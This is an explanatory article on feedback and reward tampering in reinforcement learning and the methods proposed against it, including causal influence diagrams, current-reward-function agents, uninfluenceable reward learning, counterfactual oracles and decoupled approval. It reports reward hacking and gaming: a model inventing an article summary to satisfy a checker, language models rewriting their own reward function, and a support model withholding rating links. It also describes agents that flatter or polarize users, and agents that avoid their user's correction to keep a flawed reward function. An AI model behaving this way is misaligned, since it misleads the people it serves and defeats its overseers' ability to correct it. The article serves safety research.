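# Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives: training methods that stop an AI from gaining by influencing its judge

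## Feedback tampering and how causal diagrams show an incentive

Feedback tampering is a failure in which an AI system influences the process that produces its training feedback, so that the feedback no longer measures what the system's designers wanted to measure. Researchers study it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the actions that scored high. Such a system can raise its score by getting better at its task, but it can often also do so by influencing whoever does the scoring. Several research groups have proposed training methods that stop the system from gaining by this influence while still rewarding it for improving at the task.

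Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give a simple example. A designer wants a personal assistant to be useful to its user, so they regularly ask the user to rate their satisfaction and train the assistant to increase that rating. The assistant may become more useful. It may also learn habits that change the user, for instance by making them more generous with ratings in general or giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. The rating rises in either case, so the designer can't tell from the rating alone which one happened.

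In the first version of the set-up, the *conversing user*, who talks to the assistant, is also the *rater*, whose judgment feeds into training. The second version has *rater separation*, which means the rater is a stranger who took no part in the conversation and reads the transcript afterwards. If the assistant spent twenty messages flattering its user, the rater was not the person being flattered. Rater separation surely removes some of the problem, but identifying which part takes some formal tools.

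### How human judgments become a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic vocabulary for language models. An *action* is what the system does at one step. Its *policy* is the rule that picks actions, a function from each situation to a probability distribution over the possible actions. The *reward* is the number that comes back, and an *episode* is one complete run from a starting situation to the end. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

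$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward and $T$ the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. As long as they count at all, tampering can increase the sum, because an action can change how later actions are scored.

Nobody can write down a formula $r$ for "a good answer", and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning one. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score new responses as the raters would. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model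 toward higher scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The reward model $r_\theta$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term penalizes drift from the model that training started from, with strength $\beta$. In the standard version, each episode consists of one prompt and one response. The prompt comes from a dataset, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

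### Tampering with a score and exploiting a bad one

Many undeserved high scores involve no tampering. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. In one of their tests, a model must complete a batch of tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. The model can read the checker's code, which tests only whether every task has an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The checker was badly designed but ran exactly as written, and the model exploited it without altering it.

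Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering from gaming by whether the agent influences the reward process itself. An agent can game a reward function by seeking out a situation that scores highly but that the designers never considered. Tampering requires that the agent's behavior weaken the link between the score and the task. The two categories overlap, since another test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues classify as gaming looks like tampering by this standard. It measures whether a customer service model, instructed to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, withholds the link more often from belligerent customers than from friendly ones. A model that does so has changed nobody's opinion and no code, but the ratings that arrive no longer represent the customers.

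Tampering itself comes in two kinds, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal})$$

where each $\Theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The settings start out wrong and reward rocks. A visit to the square marked "user" corrects them, but the agent can also step on two other squares that flip the settings directly. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes sets both to $+1$ and collects rocks and diamonds alike. It has *changed the reward function*. In a second grid the function stays fixed and counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows. There the agent can acquire fake diamonds, which behave like little pictures taped to the lens, and the top score goes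 to an agent that fills its view with them and walks to the goal. It has *falsified the inputs*.

Both kinds of tampering apply to the assistant. When a person does the scoring, that person acts as the reward function, and what they know about the conversation is the input. The assistant changes the function if it gradually makes its user score more generously, and it falsifies the input if it tells the user it has booked a table when it hasn't. The conversation has not lowered the stranger's standards, but the stranger reads the same false claim about the table and may be less able than the user to check it.

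(Terminology varies here. Everitt and colleagues call the whole family "reward tampering" and keep "feedback tampering" for influence over how people train or update the reward function. With human raters the wider sense is handier, since both kinds spoil the ratings.)

In a 2024 experiment reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function, though no one had trained them to. This happened in under one percent of cases in the held-out environments, after an artificial course of training that may have no natural counterpart, but retraining the models on honest behavior did not eliminate it. According to Uesato and colleagues, whether a system tampers depends on its capability and its incentives. A guarantee that relies on weak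 capability no longer holds once the system becomes more capable, so the formal work addresses incentives.

### Causal influence diagrams

The standard tool for showing an incentive to tamper with feedback is the causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) gave the first version of the analysis, and later papers cite the version in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021).

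A causal influence diagram is a graph of nodes and arrows with no loops. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes. All other variables are chance nodes (or "structure nodes"), drawn as circles. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents causal influence, which means that intervening on the first variable may change the second. An arrow into a decision node, often dotted, is an *information link* and shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. The agent cannot base its choice directly on a variable that has no information link to the decision.

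The graph contains no numbers. To get numbers, one gives every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents and some random noise. The policy determines the value of the decision node. Many different sets of functions fit the same graph, which limits what anyone can infer from the graph alone.

An assistant in actual use receives no reward, so the utility node in its diagram is a kind of fiction. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, but they argue that after developers freeze a policy and release it, the system still acts as if it were optimizing the reward it had in training. A diagram of the training set-up therefore helps to predict its later behavior. This argument depends on how well training instills the objective, which varies between systems.

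### The incentive and the test for it

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ if it can raise its objective by way of its influence on $X$. Formally, Everitt and colleagues say that the incentive exists when, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]$$

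Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. So $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ behaves as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. The question is whether the agent could change its score if it could choose its effect on $X$ separately from the other effects of its decision.

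Suppose the assistant can send a frank reply, which has quality 6 and leaves the user's mood at 0, or a flattering reply, which has quality 5 and lifts the mood to 3. The user's rating is quality plus mood, so the flattering reply gets 8 and the frank reply gets 6. To test for an incentive over mood, we keep the flattering reply but give the user the mood that the frank reply would have produced. The rating drops from 8 to 5, so the two sides of the formula differ and the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the user's mood. If the rating depended on quality alone, the frank reply would get the higher rating, 6, and swapping one mood for the other would not change it.

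Without any numbers, the graph gives a quick test. A diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

The "only if" half has a short proof. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the decision cannot alter $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, altering $X$ cannot alter the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. *MONA* (2025) uses the test to compare ordinary agents with agents that optimize only for the next step.

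The 2021 definition requires both halves of the path. The 2019 paper used a looser notion, the "intervention incentive", which requires only that the assistant would benefit from controlling $X$. For example, if a user rates more kindly after sleeping well, the assistant would benefit from controlling last night's sleep. The 2021 definition excludes such cases because no arrow runs from today's reply to last night's sleep.

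A designer can therefore remove an incentive by breaking the path at any one point. Everitt and colleagues show this with a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. If people trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and make the prediction true. The path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Stuart Armstrong proposes flipping a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens, which cuts the arrows into the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, and a machine later scores the answer against the facts. The path is broken in both cases, but the system still earns reward for correct predictions on tails.

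### What a diagram cannot settle

The phrase "if and only if" is easy to misread. A diagram *admits* an incentive when at least one set of numbers that fits the graph produces it, though other sets may not. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, but the true dependence could be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. The graph also does not rank incentives by strength. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a system's incentive to manipulate people depends on its power to influence them, which the arrows do not measure.

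Finding out whether a learning system uses an open path requires running it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a service that recommends political content to users whose opinions shift with what they see. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, consistently learned to polarize the simulated users early on, because polarized users clicked more reliably on later recommendations that matched their new views. The simulation shows that an off-the-shelf algorithm will find the path if it exists, but it is not evidence about how easily real people's opinions move, because the effect of content on opinion was built in.

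Their paper also shows how a proof that an incentive is absent can go wrong. The obvious diagram of a recommender has nodes for the click history, the recommendations and the reward. It cannot reveal an incentive to change users' opinions because it leaves opinions out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so clicks must depend on something outside the records. Adding a node for the user's opinions reveals a path from recommendation to opinion to reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a stranger omission. In the game Super Mario, certain sequences of moves make the machine run arbitrary code, so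 a player's decisions can have effects that no designer would have included in a diagram. *Discovering Agents (2022)* offers a way to recover such diagrams from experiments, by intervening on variables and observing which others respond, though its guarantee assumes agents that respond optimally to every intervention.

Even when a proof correctly shows that an agent has no incentive to influence a variable, the agent may still affect it systematically as a side effect, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. For example, an assistant that gains nothing from its user's mood can still ruin it.

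### The assistant drawn both ways

In the first version the conversing user is the rater. The decision node is the assistant's reply, with an information link from the conversation so far. Two arrows leave the reply. One goes to *help*, meaning how well the reply serves the request. The other goes to the *user's state*, meaning the user's mood, opinions and standards after reading it. Both of these have arrows into the utility node, the rating. The test finds two paths:

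- reply → help → rating
- reply → user's state → rating

The diagram therefore admits an incentive to influence help, which is the purpose of the training, and an incentive to influence the user's state, which can lead to tampering. The arrow from reply to user's state has to stay, because any reply worth reading has some effect on its reader.

In the second version, the stranger gives the rating, so the arrow from the user's state to the rating is replaced by one from a new node, the *stranger's impression*. If the stranger scores one reply and sees only the conversation that led up to it, no path leads from the reply through the user's state to the rating. If the diagram is correct, the assistant then has no instrumental control incentive over its user's mood, opinions or standards, however capable it becomes.

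A more detailed diagram shows two complications. First, if the stranger reads the whole conversation, including what the user wrote after the reply, the reply can again affect the rating through the user. A charmed user writes warmer messages, which shape the stranger's impression, so the path becomes reply → user's state → user's next message → stranger's impression → rating. Second, the reply also influences the stranger directly. The path reply → stranger's impression → rating has to stay open because good replies earn their scores through it, but persuasive bad replies can score well through it too. The stranger may even be less able than the user to see *help*, as with the table that nobody booked.

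Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives are designed to remove the unwanted paths, each under stated assumptions. A separate rater is a much cruder device, and ordinary chat training has used a version of it. How much protection it gives depends on which arrows it removes from the diagram.

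## Keeping the reward function outside the agent's influence

Changing what the agent optimizes can close a tampering path without changing the judge. Everitt and colleagues collected the older proposals of this kind, identified which path each one blocks, and tested them all on the same grid of rocks and diamonds. The standard agent on that grid flips its reward switches until rocks and diamonds both earn points. The redesigned agents behave differently, although they start with the same faulty settings, which reward rocks, and meet the same user, who can correct those settings.

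A designer could also try to isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, doubt that this will keep working, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem, in 2007, when he designed agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. His solution was to have the agent evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. Write $\Theta_t$ for the settings at time $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward they assign to the state of the world $S_t$. At time $k$ the standard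 agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

up to the last step $m$, while a current-RF agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ differs. Suppose the settings currently give $+1$ for a rock in the goal area and $-1$ for a diamond. The standard agent gains by stepping on the diamond switch, because every diamond it delivers afterwards earns a point. The current-RF agent can consider the same detour, but it scores the result with the old settings, under which each diamond still loses a point, so the detour wastes steps. The agent also can't change $\Theta_k$ itself, because its value is already set when the agent acts.

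The method requires *query access*, meaning the agent must be able to get the reward function's score for situations that have not happened. This is easy when the reward function is a program but much harder when it is a person, who can't score thousands of imagined futures before every step.

A current-RF agent's objective changes whenever its settings change, so it may undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and an agent can handle it in two ways.

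A *TI-considering* agent takes the future change into account. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do there under each possible setting, then what it should do one step earlier, and so on. Its later self may want diamonds, and by its present standards that would be a loss. The diagram therefore contains the path

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

where $R_3$ is the reward at step 3 as judged by the initial settings. The agent can influence its later settings in order to influence its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions discussed below, the only instrumental goal this creates is to *preserve* the current reward function. On the grid, the agent touches neither switch, walks around the user to avoid the correction, and gathers rocks. It never inflates its score, but it also never learns that the designers wanted diamonds.

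A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though its present objective will control all its later actions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same assumption to build agents that don't resist interruption. In the agent's planning, the later settings don't affect any reward it counts, so it has no incentive to change or protect them. On the grid, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches. The user corrects its settings as it passes, and from then on it gathers diamonds, as intended. This result depends partly on the layout, because the agent has no reason to seek the user out.

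The better version depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to change it themselves. Developers may also get one version without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes, may be TI-considering by nature. Q-learning, which learns as though its later actions will be the best available, may be TI-ignoring.

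Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested current-RF optimization in a variant of the grid where movable words spell out the reward rule. The rule correctly rewards diamonds at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent earns the most by moving the words until the rule rewards rocks. The standard agent quickly learned to do this. The current-RF agent learned to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds would be in the goal area, and maximized whichever the current rule rewarded. It left the words alone. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-RF agent was far better at collecting diamonds. This is encouraging, but the agent could read the rule directly, and because the rule was right from the start, the experiment did not test whether the agent would accept a correction.

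### Three assumptions about the reward function

The proofs for current-RF agents depend on arrows that the diagram leaves out. Everitt and colleagues state them as three assumptions:

- *The reward function is private.* It affects the world only through what the agent does. If other parties can inspect it, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
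- *The reward function is uninformative.* It carries no information about how the world will develop. If it does, a TI-considering agent may modify it just to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, provided they plan as though they will never observe the later settings.
- *The reward function is state-based.* The reward it assigns to a future moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on the reward function in force by then. Imagine a rule that gives a point whenever the diamond switch reads $+1$. Flipping the switch would then earn points even by today's rule.

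The first assumption is hard to satisfy when the judge is human. If an assistant makes its user more generous, the user gives higher ratings, but may also write warmer messages, ask for different things and come back more often. The assistant's reward may depend on all of these changes in the world. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often not hold fully, and recommend judging case by case how much harm this does.

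### Learning the reward without steering it

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does not plan for them. But an agent that is unsure what its designers want should find out, as long as it cannot choose the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this requirement, using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent says. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1.

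Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Then asking the mother amounts to choosing to be a banker, and the learning process is *riggable*. If the parents always agree, asking either of them just reveals a fact that was settled beforehand, and the process is *uninfluenceable*. Formally, let $h$ be the complete history of actions and observations, $\mu$ a possible environment, and $\xi$ the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. A learning process $\rho$, which turns histories into beliefs about the reward function, is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $\eta$ from environments to reward functions satisfies

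$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The agent's actions appear on the right-hand side only through what they reveal about $\mu$. The agent can therefore use its actions to learn which reward function is correct, but not to change which one is correct.

A weaker property, *unriggability*, requires only that no policy can shift the expected reward function. If each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, the child can't improve the odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still decides the career. Armstrong and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a chess program. A coin toss decides whether the program plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the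 sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

A riggable process can lead an agent to act in a way that is worse under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that yields $10-1=9$ while asking the father yields 1, even though asking her is worse under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the rewards will produce this kind of sacrifice, and that for an unriggable process, no relabeling will.

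Everitt and colleagues analyze two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ as a hidden fact. It starts with beliefs $P(\theta_*)$ and updates them by Bayes' rule on the states $s$ it observes and the data $d$ that users provide, given its actions $a$:

$$P(\theta_*\mid s,d,a)\ \propto\ P(\theta_*)\,P(s,d\mid\theta_*,a)$$

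The agent then maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The switches on the floor don't matter to it because nothing it does can change $\Theta_*$. On the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's square as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of updates, the agent would not revise its beliefs based on that source.

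The term $P(s,d\mid\theta_*,a)$ is difficult to specify because it includes the chance that a user with given wishes would provide given data. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the true reward, so it cannot learn this relationship from experience, and the designer has to specify it. A common choice is to treat the user as roughly rational, but that doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The approach also assumes that the intended task is fixed. If an assistant can change what its user wants, the causal diagram has an arrow into $\Theta_*$, and the protection no longer holds.

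The other construction is the *counterfactual reward function*. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone *would have written* had nobody switched the agent on gains nothing by writing a note, because its own note says nothing about what would otherwise have been there. In general, the designer picks a fixed safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

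$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)\right]$$

where $S_t$ is the real state of the world and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that would have been in place at time $t$ if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had been acting. On the grid, a suitable safe policy walks to the user and stays there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates the settings, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and it gathers diamonds.

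This avoids having to specify how wishes turn into data, but it needs a causal model of the updates that holds in both the real and the imagined world. The agent may also ignore real corrections that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Those are often the important ones, because people tend to correct a system after seeing it do something they dislike. With either construction, the agent may still have an incentive to gather information, which is usually desirable but could extend to forceful interrogation of the user.

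Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one on a small grid of their own. Money lies just north of the starting square and a stethoscope just south of it. The father stands next to the agent, the mother two squares away on the other side, and every step costs 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody counts each career as half likely to be the right one. The safe policy goes straight to the mother, so her word defines the correct career. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up and obtained these results:

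| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 in truth | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 in truth | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
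| Parents always agree | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The standard agent fails in the second row because it can keep counting the money as half deserved as long as it doesn't ask either parent, even though its beliefs already imply what either would say.

Uninfluenceable learning limits flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its reward in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if the learning process will never change. It would then have no incentive to stop people from replacing a process that had started causing problems.

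### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The coin-toss question-answerer described earlier relies on the same kind of counterfactual. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it a *counterfactual oracle*, an oracle being a system that can act only by answering questions. Tails becomes a rare "erasure" $E$, when only an automatic scorer sees the answer. If the question concerns a quantity $F$ and the oracle answers $o$, the reward is

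$$R=I_E\cdot S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule under which honest estimates do best, such as $-(F-o)^2$. Only erasures count, so the oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed amounts from 0 to 25. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. An oracle scored on its published answers could get a perfect score by predicting 10.5 for that company, since $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the fixed amounts. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the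 prediction, but not when the prediction was published, because publishing it changed the profit.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The oracle must not be able to manipulate the scorer, and its reward must cover only the current question. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then take into account that people read the second oracle's answer. The scorer must also be able to settle the question. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure occurs.

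In an online discussion titled *problems with counterfactual oracles*, critics objected that the design only moved the hard part to building a scorer that a very capable system cannot subvert, and that learning would be slow if erasures were rare. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) treats the design as just ordinary training on labeled examples with two precautions. People or machines produce the labels without any influence from the oracle's answers, and a random draw, made after the oracle has answered, decides which questions become training data. The oracle can't tell the two kinds of question apart, so its behavior in training should carry over to use. But training might still produce a system that pursues something other than its score on the current question. A commenter added that if several groups each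 ran an oracle, each oracle would learn from outcomes shaped by the others' published answers, and self-fulfilling predictions could return.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the oracle plans with, so nobody has to hide real answers.

### A frozen model of the user's preferences

Hiding answers suits forecasts better than conversation or recommendation, where people need to see the output. For a system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues propose in *Agent Incentives* rewarding *predicted* clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's opinions may still change, but those changes don't affect the reward. The system still has an incentive to show posts the user would like, because the reward depends on the clicks predicted for those posts.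 A properly frozen model would remove the extra reward that polarizing users brought in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Suppose its training data come from ordinary browsing, where people who have just read ten angry posts tend to click on an eleventh. The model may then learn that a run of angry posts makes the next one more attractive, and the recommender can exploit this even though the model never changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

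Freezing the model also has a drawback, because people change their minds for good reasons and a frozen model won't reflect those changes. If the company updates the model from the user's later clicks and keeps training the same recommender against it, the recommender can again influence its own reward, because its posts change the user's opinions, which change the clicks used to update the model. This design is the closest of these early ones to the reward model in RLHF, which developers can hold fixed while the language model trains.

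### Falsified inputs and mistaken rewards

None of this stops an agent from falsifying its inputs, as when it tapes fake diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. A *history-based* reward function takes the full record of actions and observations as input, so it can take into account how the agent came to see so many diamonds. On the second grid, it could reward only an agent that steps up once, walks right and stops, but a designer who could write that rule could just program the route instead. A *belief-based* reward function, proposed by Bill Hibbard, scores the agent's own estimate of the world instead of the camera image. Because the agent can always clear its view again, training a model to predict future images favors one that tracks where the real diamonds are. For this to work, the agent must have no incentive to alter its predictive model, which TI-ignoring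 planning can ensure, and the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

Everitt and colleagues say that their designs don't settle whether the reward function is right in the first place. The TI-considering agent, for example, protects its reward function even though that function wrongly rewards rocks. Direct learning comes closest to addressing the problem, but it relies on the designer's account of how people express what they want. A frozen preference model can also be wrong. An assistant trained against one gains nothing by changing its user's tastes, but it will still learn to flatter if the model scores flattery above help.

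## Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one taken

An agent that judges possible futures by today's reward function has to consult that function more often than any person could answer. Decoupled approval asks less of a human judge, who scores one possible action at a time in the present situation. Meanwhile, the agent takes an action that it sampled separately. If that action corrupts the scoring, the inflated score goes to the action the judge was scoring, which may not be the one that caused the corruption.

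### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed an early form of this method in *Approval directed agents* (2014). In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't search for outcomes that would please Hugh, so any foresight has to come from Hugh's opinion of the action itself. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win. Christiano accepts this limit and hopes to reduce it by letting the imagined Hugh use more time, powerful computers and assistants, including Arthur.

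*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* compares this design to agents that evaluate plans with their current reward function, because Hugh judges a plan to brainwash him before he has been brainwashed, and so rates it badly.

The comparison works for an imagined Hugh, but training needs ratings from the real Hugh, whom Arthur can influence. In one version of Christiano's proposal, Arthur learns to predict the ratings from examples, and Hugh may enter a rating for any moment and *any* action, including actions Arthur never took. Christiano expects Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, because Arthur only picks the action with the best predicted rating for the current step. But Christiano also notes that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, since Arthur's actions now affect Hugh's later behavior. He would not use this version where the stakes are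 high.

In *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016), Christiano describes a procedure specific enough to program. One learner proposes an action, and 99 times out of 100 the system carries it out. Otherwise, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores the proposal $+1$ or $-1$, and the system discards it and asks for another. The first learner therefore receives scores only for actions that the system did not take, so their consequences can't have influenced the operator. Reading a proposal could still influence the operator, and the scheme depends on the hope that no proposal can damage the operator's judgment or software merely by being looked at.

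### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) took a different approach to a similar idea in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

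They first prove that no agent can cope with every kind of corruption, so some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable. For any world whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The corruption in the mirror world can be chosen so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. The agent then behaves identically in both, and its two true rewards at each step add up to 1, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. It follows that every agent's worst-case shortfall, compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

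Everitt and colleagues add the assumption that corruption depends on where the robot is, not on what it asks about. Suppose the robot can ask about the shower from other rooms, and at most one room corrupts its readings. Then it can ask from three rooms and trust the majority. In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the robot can learn a state's true reward if it can ask about that state from more than $2q$ states, or from a single state known to be safe. They call this decoupled reinforcement learning. They consider the assumption natural for faulty sensors, but think that other sources of error, such as human irrationality, probably need different assumptions.

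In the 2017 model, the robot receives feedback about randomly chosen states, many of which may be irrelevant to what it is doing. Uesato and colleagues instead ask the judge about an action the agent might take in its current state. Their method combines Christiano's use of approval with the 2017 idea of asking about something other than what is happening.

### A decision process with corruptible feedback

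The formal setting comes from Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*. The usual model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has states $\mathcal S$, actions $\mathcal A$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a transition rule $f$ that gives the next state, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. In this model the same reward defines success and trains the agent. Kumar and colleagues separate the two roles, because nothing the agent does can change the definition of the task, while the training signal has to pass through a world that the agent can change. Their *corrupt feedback MDP* is the tuple

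$$\mu=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal D,\mathcal K,p_0,f,r,\gamma,c)$$

where $\mathcal K$ is the set of questions the agent can put to the judge, $\mathcal D$ the set of possible answers, and $c$ a corruption function. The agent's designer also chooses a feedback function $\delta$, which gives the judge's true answer to each question. Each step runs as follows:

1. In state $S_t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
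2. The judge's true feedback is $D_{t+1}=\delta(S_t,K_t)$.
3. The world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, which depends on $A_t$.
4. The learning algorithm receives $\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1})$.

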